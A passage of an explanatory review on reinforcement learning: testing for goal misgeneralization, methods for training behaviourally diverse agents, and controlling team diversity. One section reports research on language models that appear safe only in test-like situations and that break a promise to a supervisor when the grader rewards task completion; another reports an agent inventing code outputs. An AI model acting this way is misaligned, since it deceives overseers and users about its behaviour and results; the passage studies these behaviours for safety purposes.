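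The figure of 82 in 100 is probably too high for agents that learn from a reward. These networks all copied the same actions from the same data, whereas each reward-trained agent gathers its own experience.

### A test procedure

A tester can start by listing everything that was true whenever the agent earned a reward, such as where the goal was, what it looked like and what was next to it. With a shaped reward, the tester needs a list for each bonus, because a robot rewarded for approaching a bin also earns that reward for approaching whatever stands beside it. The tester should look at the observations in the form the network receives them, because the vanishing line and the colour grids would be easy to miss on a normal screen.

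The tester then builds situations that separate two features while changing as little else as possible. For the foraging robot, the tester could move the original bin to the south wall and put a bin of another colour in the north-east corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls and starting position of one maze fixed and moved only the cheese, which gave them 122 versions and showed at which positions each agent failed to find it. If the agent can choose between two objects, each should be visible and reachable without crossing the other, and they should be equally far away on average. The tester can use an invisible object to measure how often the agent reaches something by accident.

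Some differences depend on features that nobody thought to list. A program can search for them by looking for levels with high regret, where the agent's return falls far short of the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used such searches during training, and in most cases they picked out distinguishing levels far more often than random sampling did. But regret is hard to estimate when nobody knows the best possible return, and in Keys and Chests a poor estimate made one of these methods do worse than ordinary training. Searching for high regret also can't help if the designer hasn't decided which outcome is right, as with the gem and the line.

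Every run should face the same situations, and preference and skill should be measured separately. An average can mislead for either measure. An agent that takes 4 steps in 60% of levels and gets stuck for 500 steps in the rest has a mean of about 200 steps, although its median is 4. If half the agents always choose one object and half always choose the other, the average preference is 50%, the same as if no agent had a preference. Plotting each agent as a point, with preference on one axis and skill on the other, distinguishes a split group from an indifferent one.

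### A test for language models

Language models may behave differently when they recognise a test. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes models that learned shortcuts such as appearing safe only in test-like situations. In some cases, their normal scores stayed level or improved while the shortcuts became more common.

In training, the grader (the automated process that scores the model's answers) often rewards what the developer intends. As long as it does, a reward-seeking model and one that follows the developer's intentions act alike. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between them by changing what the model believes about the grader.

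Simply stating a new preference in the prompt is unreliable, because the model may suspect a trap. The researchers instead train two copies of the model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that present the preference as fact. For one copy, the documents state that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, they state the reverse. The measure is

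gap = share of comprehensions from the first copy − share from the second.

A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader. The documents have to describe a conflict between what the grader rewards and what someone else wants, because otherwise the model might equate what the grader rewards with what users want.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained each of several models to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly indicated that the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers think this model had learned its aim less well than the others.

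They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew during the run, though the increase was uncertain on some of them. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task. The documents stated either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often the model broke its promise:

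| Version of the model | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

These versions come from one run, so they show how a model changed during training but not how much separately trained models differ. Measuring that difference would require at least two extra rounds of training for each run. A small gap also wouldn't prove that a model ignores the grader, because the models didn't always recall the documents while working on a task.

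### Does reward always come first?

When several goals earn the same reward, inductive bias helps determine which one an agent learns. Inductive bias is the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to learn some things more readily than others. On one view, training first selects the policies with the highest reward, and inductive bias matters only in determining which of them the agent learns.

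*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, suggests that a network usually learns the simplest goal because more settings of its weights would produce it. In CoinRun, going to the end of the level is simpler than collecting the coin and then going to the end. A reader replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than simplicity, which fits Brown and Young's finding that early goals persist.

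The cheese maze provides evidence against the tie-breaker view. If the cheese can appear anywhere in a region at the top right, going to the corner often misses it and so earns less reward than going to the cheese. If reward always came first, agents should then learn to go to the cheese. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region, and agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. In later tests of a network trained with a 5 by 5 region, the mouse didn't reliably go to either the cheese or the corner. Critics of the tie-breaker view concluded that the network had learned several goals that took effect in different situations, and that not all of them would maximise reward if pursued alone.

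However, this doesn't show that the network gave up any reward in training. A mouse that heads for the top right and then goes to the cheese once it is close would do very well in training but still miss cheese elsewhere in the maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues provide stronger evidence that agents can give up reward. When 1% of the training levels in their corner maze were distinguishing, going to the cheese would have earned slightly more reward than going to the corner, but ordinary training still produced agents that went to the corner. The small difference in reward apparently had little effect on which behaviour the agents learned.

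The strict tie-breaker view may have few defenders, because it implies that training should nearly always produce networks that memorise their training levels, and researchers don't generally expect that. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the weaker claim that training favours motivations whose behaviour earns high reward. Very different motivations can meet that condition, including a desire for reward itself and an almost arbitrary long-term goal. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, warns that the model leaves out how an AI's reflection might change its motivations.

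A tester should consider goals that yield slightly less than the best return as well as goals that tie exactly, including ties between parts of a shaped reward.

### What a few runs can show about safety

Two agents are enough to show that training on a reward does not determine a behaviour. If one skilled agent goes to the gem and another to the line, the next training run could produce either behaviour. Agreement between agents is much weaker evidence, because they may all have learned the same wrong goal, as the CoinRun agents did. Several reward-seeking models might also all pass a safety test because they recognise it as a test and expect honesty to earn reward.

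A small set of runs will probably miss behaviour that appears in only one run in 500. But adding seeds is no substitute for testing more situations. Testing a thousand taxi policies only in situations with five jobs would not show how they handle seven.

Someone who plans to use one particular agent should concentrate on testing that agent, because the others mainly show which faults to look for. If they expect to retrain it, they also need to know how much behaviour varies between runs, and to test each new agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that training the largest AI models hundreds of times isn't feasible, so an explanation of one model's behaviour may not hold for a retrained copy. They cite a study in which Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies of the language model BERT with different seeds. BERT learned from text rather than a reward, but the copies' results on a gender bias test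 still ranged from about 0.2 to 0.7.

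## Training a set of agents to find different strategies

Repeating the same training is a slow way to find a strategy with a small basin of attraction, because most new runs find the same strategies as earlier ones. Anyone who needs several strategies to test a game or prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners can change the training instead. Some methods keep the task reward and add pressure for agents to behave differently, while others vary the task reward between agents.

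Either way, the agents no longer share one training signal. If one walking robot earns a bonus for keeping its left foot down and another for keeping it up, the difference between their gaits is weak evidence of what the original reward would have produced. Scoring both robots on the original reward can still show how well each gait performs on it.

### SIPO: one agent after another

Fu and colleagues designed SIPO to train agents in sequence and make each new one differ from all the earlier ones. It works in four steps:

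1. Train a policy on the task reward alone and record the states it visits.
2. Start a new policy from scratch. At every step, give it the task reward plus a bonus for being far from the recorded states of each earlier policy.
3. Keep adjusting the weight of each bonus during training. Raise it while the new policy is closer to that earlier policy than a threshold δ, and lower it once the distance exceeds δ.
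4. Record the states that the new policy visits, and go back to step 2.

The reward at each step is therefore

r + α Σ λⱼrⱼ,

where r is the task reward, rⱼ is the bonus for differing from policy j, λⱼ is its adjustable weight and α is a fixed scale. Once the policy is far enough from all the others, the weights fall towards zero and it trains almost entirely on the task. This adjustment turned out to be essential in football. With fixed weights, SIPO found only one passing route with three attackers, and training did not converge at all for counter-attacks and corner kicks.

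When agents are trained in sequence, an early agent can block better combinations. For example, strategies might lie at positions 0, 4 and 8 on a line, with returns of 9, 10 and 9, while everything further out returns 2. If two agents must be at least 6 apart, the best pair is 0 and 8, with a total return of 18. But the first agent would choose position 4, which rules out both of the others and leaves the second agent with a return of 2, for a total of 12. If the minimum distance were 3, the second agent could still choose position 0, for a total of 19.

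Fu and colleagues proved that agents trained in sequence with a threshold of δ/2 always have at least as high a total return as the best set that could be trained jointly with a threshold of δ. For example, when the third agent is trained, the two before it each rule out every strategy within δ/2 of their own. No two members of the joint set can be within δ/2 of the same earlier agent, because they would then be less than δ apart. At least one of the joint set's three highest-return members therefore remains available, and the third agent can do at least as well as that member. The same argument applies to every agent in the sequence.

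So training in sequence is guaranteed to lose no return if the required distance is halved. This assumes that every agent finds the best policy its constraint allows, which rarely happens in real training. In practice, the main benefit of training in sequence may be that it is easier. In a small navigation task with four landmarks, agents trained in sequence found 3.5 of them on average, and agents trained jointly found 2.0. With five landmarks, the averages were 4.5 and 2.2.

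In football, Fu and colleagues tried two versions of the bonus. SIPO-RBF penalises states close to recorded ones, and SIPO-WD trains a second network to estimate the earth mover's distance between the two policies' states. The table gives the average number of distinct passing routes in sets of four teams, with the average win rate in brackets.

| Scenario | Plain repeated runs | SIPO-RBF | SIPO-WD |
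|---|---|---|---|
| Three attackers | 2.7 (92%) | 3.0 (93%) | 3.0 (82%) |
| Counter-attack | 1.7 (50%) | 3.3 (70%) | 3.0 (41%) |
| Corner kick | 2.0 (71%) | 2.7 (72%) | 3.0 (56%) |

With only three sets per method, a difference of 0.3 routes means little, but the gain in counter-attacks is large. In longer sequences with three attackers, SIPO-WD also found a "one-two", in which a player passes, runs past the defender and gets the ball back. None of the comparison methods found this.

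The later teams were much weaker than the first, which the averages do not show. For corner kicks, SIPO-WD's first team won 78% of the time and its fourth won 31%. For counter-attacks, the figures were 48% and 17%. One winning episode is enough to record a passing route, so a team that usually fails adds as much to the count as a team that usually wins.

The loss in return also depends on the distance measure. In a humanoid walking task, the fourth SIPO-RBF agent earned 52% less than the first, while the fourth SIPO-WD agent earned only 8% less. The SIPO-WD agents also differed more in the forces they applied at their joints. Both versions averaged well below ordinary PPO, which earned about 5,300. The pressure to differ can't explain all of that gap, since SIPO-WD's first agent trained without that pressure and earned only about 3,900.

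SIPO keeps the environment and the task reward constant, but it takes time because it trains the agents one after another. It can also produce trivial differences if the state includes irrelevant features. Fu and colleagues reduced this risk in football by comparing only the positions and velocities of the attackers and the ball.

### RePPO: agents that repel one another

RePPO, which Hedayatian and colleagues published in October 2026, trains all the agents at the same time. It starts from an objective that adds up the agents' qualities and subtracts a penalty for every pair that behaves alike:

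S = Σ fᵢ − Σ √(fᵢfⱼ) exp(−dᵢⱼ²/ℓ²).

Here fᵢ is the quality of agent i, measured by its return, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the behaviour descriptors of agents i and j. The constant ℓ sets the distance over which the penalty acts, and the second sum runs over all pairs of agents.

Two identical agents, each with a quality of 100, give S = 200 − 100 = 100, the same as one agent alone. If one of them switches to a completely different behaviour with a quality of 60, S rises to 160. S would still rise to 110 if the new behaviour had a quality of only 10, because the objective increases with quality but sets no minimum.

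To raise S, an agent has to move its descriptor away from its neighbours' descriptors. Because a descriptor adds up signals recorded at every step, a reward on those signals is enough to move it. If an agent's neighbours rarely touch the ground with the left foot, for example, the agent earns a little extra for each step on which its own left foot is down. The exact reward for agent k is

W_k r + c_k · m,

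where r is the task reward, m is the list of signals and c_k points away from the neighbours. Two agents with identical descriptors don't push each other at all, so small chance differences have to start the process. For two agents of fixed quality, the push is strongest when their descriptors are about 0.71ℓ apart, and it fades beyond that.

The weight on the task is

W_k = 1 − ½ Σ √(fᵢ/f_k) exp(−d_ik²/ℓ²),

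summed over all the other agents. This causes trouble early in training, when the agents are much alike. In a set of 32 nearly identical agents, W_k is about 1 − 31/2 = −14.5, so each agent gains by doing worse at the task. When the researchers used this exact weight to train Humanoid robots, training collapsed for every seed. The best agents reached an average return of only 282, compared with 8,336 when the weight was fixed at 1.

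RePPO therefore always gives the task a weight of 1. It also uses only an agent's nearest neighbours and caps the strength of the push, so it no longer follows S exactly. The table compares RePPO agents with the same number of ordinary PPO agents. Mean scores exclude agents that were filtered out as failed.

| Task | Vendi Score, ordinary PPO | Vendi Score, RePPO | Change in mean score | Change in best score |
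|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1.04 | 6.02 | −52% | −6% |
| Ant | 1.10 | 1.82 | −18% | −6% |
| Walker2D | 1.15 | 4.59 | −35% | +2% |
| Humanoid | 1.28 | 6.38 | −9% | −5% |
| *Seaquest* | 1.50 | 4.33 | +26% | +77% |
| *Boxing* | 1.72 | 2.96 | −2% | +2% |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 2.30 | 3.38 | −6% | −5% |
| *Asterix* | 2.46 | 4.01 | 0% | +2% |

Diversity lowered the robots' average performance because unusual patterns of foot contact are often slower. The best robot in each set lost little, so someone who wants one good agent and some alternatives gives up less than the average loss. In most of the Atari games, diversity hardly lowered the score, and in *Seaquest* it led to the better-scoring strategy near the surface.

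The language models also lost only about one percentage point of accuracy. The Vendi Score rose from 1.04 to 1.85 for Qwen3 and from 1.03 to 2.57 for Granite, and a classifier could now tell which agent had written a solution more than 80% of the time. Instructing the original models to write in different styles produced much less diversity and reduced accuracy more.

But the agents mostly learned to present their solutions differently. One Qwen3 agent included Python code in 92% of its solutions, almost always after solving the problem in words. It couldn't run the code, so it made up the output, and only half of the made-up outputs matched what the code would have printed. One Granite agent sometimes repeated the same check several times.

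Training diversified the agents' style rather than their methods, because the descriptors measured style. Agents with different methods should have solved more problems between them, but with 40 attempts at each problem, the diverse Qwen3 agents solved 71.5% and the ordinary ones 71.3%. For Granite, the figures were 79.1% and 79.3%.

### How much score to give up

The cap on RePPO's push controls the trade-off between score and diversity. Hedayatian and colleagues varied it on Humanoid, with three sets of 32 agents at each setting (five with no push).

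| Cap on the push | Vendi Score | Mean return | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary PPO) | 1.28 | 6,744 | 8,601 |
| 0.1 | 3.92 | 6,093 | 8,553 |
| 1 | 6.33 | 6,200 | 8,336 |
| 2 | 6.66 | 5,788 | 7,740 |
| 8 | 6.70 | 4,691 | 6,817 |

Most of the diversity comes with only a small loss of return. Raising the cap from 0 to 1 adds about five effective agents and lowers the mean return by 8%. Raising it from 1 to 8 adds less than half an effective agent and lowers the mean return by another 24%. The point beyond which a higher cap adds little diversity will differ in other tasks, and on HalfCheetah even the standard setting halved the mean return. Trying three or four strengths before a long training run shows roughly where that point is.

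The number of agents also matters if the total amount of training is fixed. Doubling the Humanoid set to 64 agents raised the Vendi Score from 6.33 to 6.97, but each agent received half as much training and the mean return fell to 5,522.

### Archives of many agents

Archive methods were the usual way to train diverse agents before RePPO. The best-known one, MAP-Elites, divides the space of possible descriptors into cells and keeps the best policy it has found for each cell. It creates new policies by altering or combining stored ones. A new policy enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the policy already there.

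Each policy competes only within its own cell, so the archive can keep a slow but unusual gait alongside a fast common one. The disadvantage is that the archive can need many cells. Dividing each of Ant's four descriptors into ten gives 10,000 cells, and a fifth descriptor would make it 100,000. In the comparison by Hedayatian and colleagues, RePPO trained 32 agents for 64 million steps each, about 2 billion in total. The same budget spread evenly over an archive of 1,024 cells would allow 2 million steps per cell.

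Weak agents are therefore common in archives, and in Ant they made the archives look very diverse. Many of the stored robots stood almost still and filled different cells by holding different combinations of legs off the ground. The survival bonus gave them enough return to pass a lenient filter. The archives' Vendi Scores fell sharply as the researchers raised the required return, and two of the four archive methods had no Ant agents left at the threshold used in the main comparison.

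Archive methods did better on other tasks. On HalfCheetah, DCRL-ME nearly matched RePPO in both diversity and mean return, and it kept 1,024 usable agents, compared with RePPO's 30. Another archive method, PPGA, trained the best Humanoid agent, with a return of 9,907, although it used a third more training steps. Hedayatian and colleagues recommend archives for exhaustive coverage of possible behaviours and RePPO for a small set of useful agents.

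### Reward randomisation

SIPO, RePPO and archives all need a measure of behavioural difference, and a poor measure misdirects their search for strategies. Reward randomisation doesn't need such a measure. Tang and colleagues train agents on randomly altered versions of the reward, score them all on the original reward, and fine-tune the best on it if necessary.

They developed the method for games such as the stag hunt, where ordinary training almost always ends with both players hunting hares. Suppose someone draws all four payoffs at random between −1 and 1, trains a pair of hunters on each of N such games, and then tests the pairs on the original game. According to Tang and colleagues' theorem, the chance that at least one pair has learned to hunt the stag is at least

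1 − 0.6ᴺ.

The probability of success is 92% with five games and 99.4% with ten, regardless of the loss for a lone stag hunter in the original game. With a loss of 100, ten ordinary restarts would have at most an 18% chance of success.

The method works because many random games make the stag easy to find. In a quarter of them, tracking the stag earns a higher reward whatever the other hunter does. In another quarter, both "stag, stag" and "hare, hare" are stable, and on average their basins are equally large. So if the hunters follow the exact gradient in small steps, they learn to hunt the stag in 3/8 of all random games. This is slightly less than the 0.4 in the theorem, whose proof also includes some games in which both hunters start moving towards the stag but end up making opposite choices. The corrected bound is 1 − 0.625ᴺ, or 99.1% for ten games, so the conclusion hardly changes.

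Larger games have too many possible rewards to draw one at random, so Tang and colleagues keep the list of rewarded events and change only what each is worth. In their game Monster-Hunt, two agents move around a grid. Each earns 5 when they catch a monster together and 2 for eating an apple, and loses 2 for meeting the monster alone. In an altered version where only catching the monster together earned anything, the agents learned to meet in one cell and wait there for the monster. A better strategy is to meet and then walk towards the monster together. Agents trained on altered rewards learned it only occasionally, but after fine-tuning they always used it.

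The most surprising strategies came from *Agar.io*, where players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. In a version without a penalty for losing mass, agents trained without a reward for eating each other scored 6.0 on the original reward. Fine-tuning raised their score to 8.9, while the same number of ordinary training runs reached only 3.3. The successful agents hunted together, then took turns splitting off part of their mass for the other to eat.

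Reward randomisation keeps the rules of the game and the list of rewarded events constant. It requires a separate training run for each altered reward, and many of those runs may produce agents that are useless in the original game. It also only finds strategies that some mixture of the listed events encourages.

### Different shapings for different partners

A varied set of agents can serve as practice partners. Tang and colleagues trained one Monster-Hunt agent with a random partner from such a set in each episode, without telling it which partner it had. When tested with unfamiliar partners, the agent took part in about 21 joint catches per episode with a cooperative one, but fewer than 3 with one that only ate apples, in which case it ate apples too.

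*Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* applies a similar idea to *Overcooked*, a game in which players prepare and deliver meals together. Everyone wants to deliver meals, but developers may shape the reward differently, for example by giving more for picking up a dish or for standing near a pot. The study's training reward is

sparse reward + Σ w_k f_k,

with six features f_k and weights w_k between 0 and 10. It compares four ways to choose ten sets of weights:

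- Random choice draws every weight independently.
- A stratified grid divides each weight's range into ten parts and uses each part once.
- A small neural network, trained on the results of 41 earlier sets of weights, predicts which of 1,000 random sets will score best.
- A language model sees the same 41 results and suggests sets that should score well and lead to different behaviour.

For each set of weights, the researchers trained a population of varied agents, plus one more agent that learned to cooperate with all of them. The ten resulting agents then voted on every action. Their test partners had trained on other, randomly chosen weights. The last three columns of the table give the sparse reward in three kitchens.

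| Weights | Share of possible range covered | Random3 | Random0_Medium | Unident_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified grid | 97% | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| Neural network | 63% | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |
| Language model | 83% | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Random | 92% | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Same weights ten times | – | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Same weights, one population | – | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |

Voting alone improved results a lot, as the last two rows show, and varying the weights improved them further. But the widest spread of weights wasn't the best. Random weights covered nearly all of the range and did worst of the four in two kitchens, while the neural network covered the smallest part of it and came first in two kitchens.

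Part of the gain may come from better weights rather than more varied ones. If the weights that the researchers repeated ten times were poor, almost any other choice would have helped. Repeating the best single set of weights ten times would separate the two effects. The study also measured variation in the weights but not in the agents' behaviour, and different weights can lead to the same behaviour. Training ten populations for 100 million steps each takes a lot of compute, so it would be worth checking this on a smaller scale first.

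### A distribution over rewards

A designer may be unsure which reward is right, for instance because users making the same request want different things. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that an agent should behave diversely because of this uncertainty. Their framework, ROSA, trains one policy on a distribution of reward functions.

Averaging the rewards wouldn't be enough, because some single action is always best for the average. ROSA instead draws several actions from the policy and, in its main version, counts only the best of them under each reward function:

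J = average over rewards R of [expected maximum of R(y₁), …, R(yₙ)].

Suppose two rewards are equally likely, and one pays 1 for answer A while the other pays 1 for answer B. A policy that always gives answer A has J = 0.5. With n = 2, a policy that picks A or B with equal probability has a 75% chance of giving the rewarded answer at least once in its two tries, so J = 0.75. If the first reward has a probability of 70% instead, the best policy for n = 2 gives answer A 70% of the time. Ordinary training on the average reward would teach the agent to give answer A every time.

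GX-Chen and colleagues proved that if m equally likely rewards each favour a different answer, the best policy gives all m answers equally often when n is at least 2. However, a very large n slows learning, because almost any mixture then includes every answer. They suggest keeping n below 2m.

The best policy under an entropy bonus can give answers that are bad under every reward, and a bonus for diverse answers can rank a varied but poor policy above a better one. ROSA avoids both problems, but someone has to give it extra information, the distribution of rewards. If that distribution leaves out what some users want, the agent has no reason to learn it.

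This is diversity within one agent, and agents trained in ten separate runs on the same distribution should all learn the same mixture of answers. That may be enough for offering users several answers, but training ten agents with different habits requires another method.

### Finding holes in a hockey goalkeeper's defence

*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical use of these ideas at the games company Electronic Arts. Testers of the ice hockey game *NHL 26* look for exploits, tricks that beat the computer-controlled goalkeeper too easily. The researchers trained an attacker to find such tricks, rewarding it for each goal and adding shaping rewards for moving the puck closer to the goal and for taking promising shots.

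Twenty ordinary runs with different seeds produced only two strategies. Nine agents learned a snapshot from the left of the goal, and eleven learned a backhand from the right. A tester would have had to fix the weaknesses that both strategies exploited before more runs were likely to uncover others.

The researchers' method, RAID, trains agents in sequence like SIPO, but with a simpler rule. After each agent finishes training, RAID records its average shot position and most common type of shot over 100 goals. Later agents get no reward for a goal scored with the same type of shot from within 2 metres of that position. The development team helped choose this rule, and testers can change it without knowing anything about reinforcement learning. They can also start with a list of tricks they already know.

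RAID found ten strategies in its first ten attempts in each of two runs. When the researchers first showed their results to the development team, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. The rule covers only the shot, but it also changed what the agents did before shooting. For example, two agents that scored from almost the same place with different types of shot approached that place from opposite sides.

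The longer of the two runs lasted 30 attempts and took 48 hours. Eleven of the later agents scored in less than 10% of their attempts. RAID left them off the list so that a poor agent wouldn't block a good strategy, which also kept weak agents from being counted as diverse. Only 3 of the last 11 attempts produced a usable strategy, a reasonable sign that it was time to stop.

The rule can miss part of an agent's strategy because it describes each agent by a single average position. One agent learned to shoot from either of two places, depending on where it started. About a third of its shots were more than 2 metres from the average, so the next agent could still earn full reward for copying them. In the worst case, an agent might score equally often from two places 5 metres apart. The average would then be 2.5 metres from each, so RAID would exclude an area from which no agent had shot, and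 the next agent could copy the whole strategy without losing any reward.

Fuchs and colleagues suggest grouping an agent's shots into clusters, which would let RAID record each shooting position separately. RAID also missed the strategy of an agent that learned to score without shooting, because it initially recorded only shots. The researchers then corrected the program. People found both problems by looking at individual goals instead of relying on the list.

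### What a deliberately varied set can show

A varied set of agents is good evidence that a strategy exists, and the designer can learn how well it does by scoring it on the original reward. But the set doesn't show how often ordinary training would find that strategy. The twenty ordinary hockey runs are more useful for that. If a strategy is missing from all twenty, we can be 95% confident that it would appear in fewer than 14% of such runs.

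The hockey study also doesn't show whether ordinary training overlooked equally good strategies. The other strategies scored in at least 10% of attempts, but the two that ordinary training found may have been the best. Finding out would require comparing all the strategies' returns under the original reward, including the shaping terms.

Training can also continue on the original reward after the pressure to differ is removed. If an agent keeps its strategy, that strategy is probably stable under the original reward, even if ordinary training rarely finds it. If the agent drifts back to the usual strategy, only the extra pressure was sustaining the different one. Tang and colleagues' fine-tuning in effect tests this. In the version of *Agar.io* with a penalty for losing mass, the agents changed their strategy somewhat but went on cooperating. Cooperative catches fell from 2.2 to 2.0 per episode,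 while solo catches rose from 0.4 to 0.7 and the score improved from 3.8 to 4.3.

A varied set of agents may still miss some strategies. RAID's two runs found mostly similar strategies in a different order, but each found at least one that the other did not. Fuchs and colleagues therefore warn testers not to assume an exploit is fixed just because a new run fails to find it. To confirm the fix, a tester has to try the recorded strategy by hand.

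## Fixing or reducing diversity

The designer of a robot team can use Diversity Control to set how much its members differ, so that they divide the work but still share basic skills. Someone who retrains an agent every month may instead want each new agent to behave like the last one, and behaviour-consistent reinforcement learning makes separate runs more alike. One method can't replace the other, because a team can have the intended diversity and still divide the work differently in every run.

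### Setting a team's diversity

Diversity Control, or DiCo, comes from *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. It constrains the policies and leaves the reward alone. Each agent's policy is the sum of a part that all agents share and a deviation of its own:

πᵢ(o) = π_shared(o) + (target / measured) × δᵢ(o).

Here o is an observation and δᵢ is agent i's deviation. "Measured" is the System Neural Diversity of the deviations before scaling, that is, their average pairwise distance given the same observations.

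Suppose two robots each control one motor, with commands between −1 and 1, and the designer sets a target diversity of 0.5. At a junction, their deviations from the shared part of the command are 0.1 and −0.3, a distance of 0.4. In a corridor, both deviations are 0.2, a distance of 0. If the robots see the junction and the corridor equally often, the measured diversity is 0.2, so DiCo multiplies every deviation by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The deviations become 0.25 and −0.75 at the junction, a distance of 1.0, and both become 0.5 in the corridor, so the average distance is now 0.5. If the shared part is 0.1, the robots send commands of 0.35 and −0.65 at the junction, and both send 0.6 in the corridor.

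The shared part cancels when DiCo compares two agents, so multiplying the deviations by 2.5 multiplies every distance by 2.5, and the average distance matches the target. The target fixes only this average, and the agents still learn where to differ. In a navigation task with two agents and a separate goal for each, they differed most between the goals, where they had to move in opposite directions, and little where both goals were in the same direction.

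The deviations change during training, so DiCo keeps a running average of their measured diversity. Making this average react faster reduces the initial overshoot of the target but makes the team's diversity fluctuate more. Agents could also meet the target without behaving differently, by sending different commands that all exceed what the motor can do. To prevent this, DiCo penalises commands outside the allowed range.

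In a task called Sampling, three agents start together in the middle of a field, and the team collects the reward in each cell the first time an agent visits it. With a target of 0, the agents moved as a group and covered one area. Without any target, they set off in different directions but later converged on the same part of the field and revisited some cells. They earned the most reward with a target of 5, when they left the centre roughly 120 degrees apart, zigzagged outwards and came back without crossing paths.

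A high diversity target hurts performance when agents should act alike. In a version of the navigation task with one goal for both agents, reward fell as the target rose. At a target of 1, only one agent reached the goal, because the other had to behave differently. In another task, four agents inside a large package had to push it to a goal. Teams with a target of 0 or 0.1 learned faster than teams without a target, which became more diverse than the task required.

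An intermediate diversity target may work best. In Bettini and colleagues' soccer experiments, a target of 0.2 worked better than 0.1 or 0.5 in two-a-side games without kicking. In five-a-side games with kicking, teams without a target became extremely diverse and failed to learn the task. In teams with controlled diversity, one player became a goalkeeper, although all players had identical bodies and shared one reward.

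The researchers then took the best uniform five-a-side team and the best diverse one, both of which scored in nearly every match against their training opponent, and had them play each other 10,000 times. The diverse team had more of the ball and won 50.6% of the matches, with the rest divided between draws and losses. Teams with equal training scores therefore performed differently against a new opponent. However, the comparison used one team of each kind, so another pair of runs might give a different result.

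### When a reward favours different agents

Whether diversity can pay depends on how the reward combines the agents' efforts. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, analyse teams whose agents each divide one unit of effort among several tasks. An inner function turns the efforts on each task into a task score, and an outer function combines the task scores into the team's reward. The heterogeneity gain is

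ΔR = best reward with any division of effort − best reward when all agents divide their effort identically.

Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks. A task's score is the largest effort that either agent puts into it, and the team's reward is the lower of the two scores. If each agent specialises in a different task, both scores are 1 and so is the reward. Identical agents do best by splitting their effort evenly, which gives a reward of 0.5, so the gain from diversity is 0.5. If a task's score were the average effort instead, specialists and identical agents would both earn 0.5, and the gain would be zero.

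Whether diversity helps depends on how the inner function's score changes when the same total effort is spread less evenly among the agents. If the score always rises, the function is strictly Schur-convex. The sum of squares is an example, because one full effort scores 1 and two half efforts score only 0.5. Amir and colleagues proved that diversity then increases the reward a team can achieve, unless identical agents do best by all putting their full effort into one task. The proof assumes that a higher score on any task always raises the team's reward. If the score never rises when effort is spread less evenly, diversity brings no gain. Balch's foraging teams fit this pattern. Their score was the total number of deliveries, and diverse teams had no advantage.

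The rule changes if agents can't split their effort. Two identical agents that must each choose one task will always choose the same one and leave the other undone, so specialists gain 0.5 even when the task score is the average effort.

Amir and colleagues tested the theory by training some teams with separate networks and others with one shared network. One test used a shaped reward in football. Two agents earned reward for moving the ball towards the goal and keeping a defender away from it. The researchers added a reward term for how closely the agents attended to the ball and to the defender, and varied how that term combined the two agents' efforts.

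| Score for each task | How the two scores combine | Predicted gain | Measured gain, six seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effort | Lower score | Yes | 1.76 ± 0.72 |
| Largest effort | Average | Yes | 1.18 ± 0.11 |
| Average effort | Average | No | 0.01 ± 0.07 |
| Smallest effort | Lower score | No | −0.08 ± 0.73 |

One term in a shaped reward can therefore determine whether a team benefits from diversity, even when the other terms stay the same.

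The evidence from a game of tag was less clear. Two chasers earned reward in proportion to the share of two runners they had caught, and the theory predicted a gain. The measured gain was 0.36, with a standard deviation of 1.44 over nine runs, so the true gain could easily be zero. In a larger game, eight chasers needed to catch only one of three runners. The theory predicted no gain, and separate networks scored about 3.7 less than a shared one. Separate networks usually need more training because each learns from only one agent's experience, which may explain the lower score.

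Agents that share a network can also take on different roles if they observe different things. When Amir and colleagues gave agents a sensor for nearby teammates, the advantage of separate networks shrank as the sensor's range increased. Agents with the same network could detect each other and head for different goals. System Neural Diversity doesn't measure this division of labour.

HetGPS is a search method for rewards that are hard to analyse. It trains a team with separate networks alongside a team with a shared one, and adjusts the reward to widen the gap between their returns. In a task where agents had to reach several goals, the search started with a reward that averaged the agents' efforts on each goal and then averaged the scores across goals. It moved towards a reward that counts only the largest effort on each goal and the lowest score across goals, as the theory predicts. The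 search can also run in reverse to find rewards for which a shared network is enough. HetGPS needs a simulator that can calculate how small changes in the reward affect the return.

### Finding the target during training

The theory shows whether diversity can pay, but not which target to give DiCo. Trying nine targets takes nine training runs, and more if each needs several seeds. Patel and Jerath (2026), in *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the target within a single run instead. Their method, ADiCo, repeats these steps:

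1. Add a small oscillation to the current target, so that DiCo's actual target is sometimes slightly above it and sometimes slightly below.
2. Train the agents for one cycle and measure their average return over 200 episodes.
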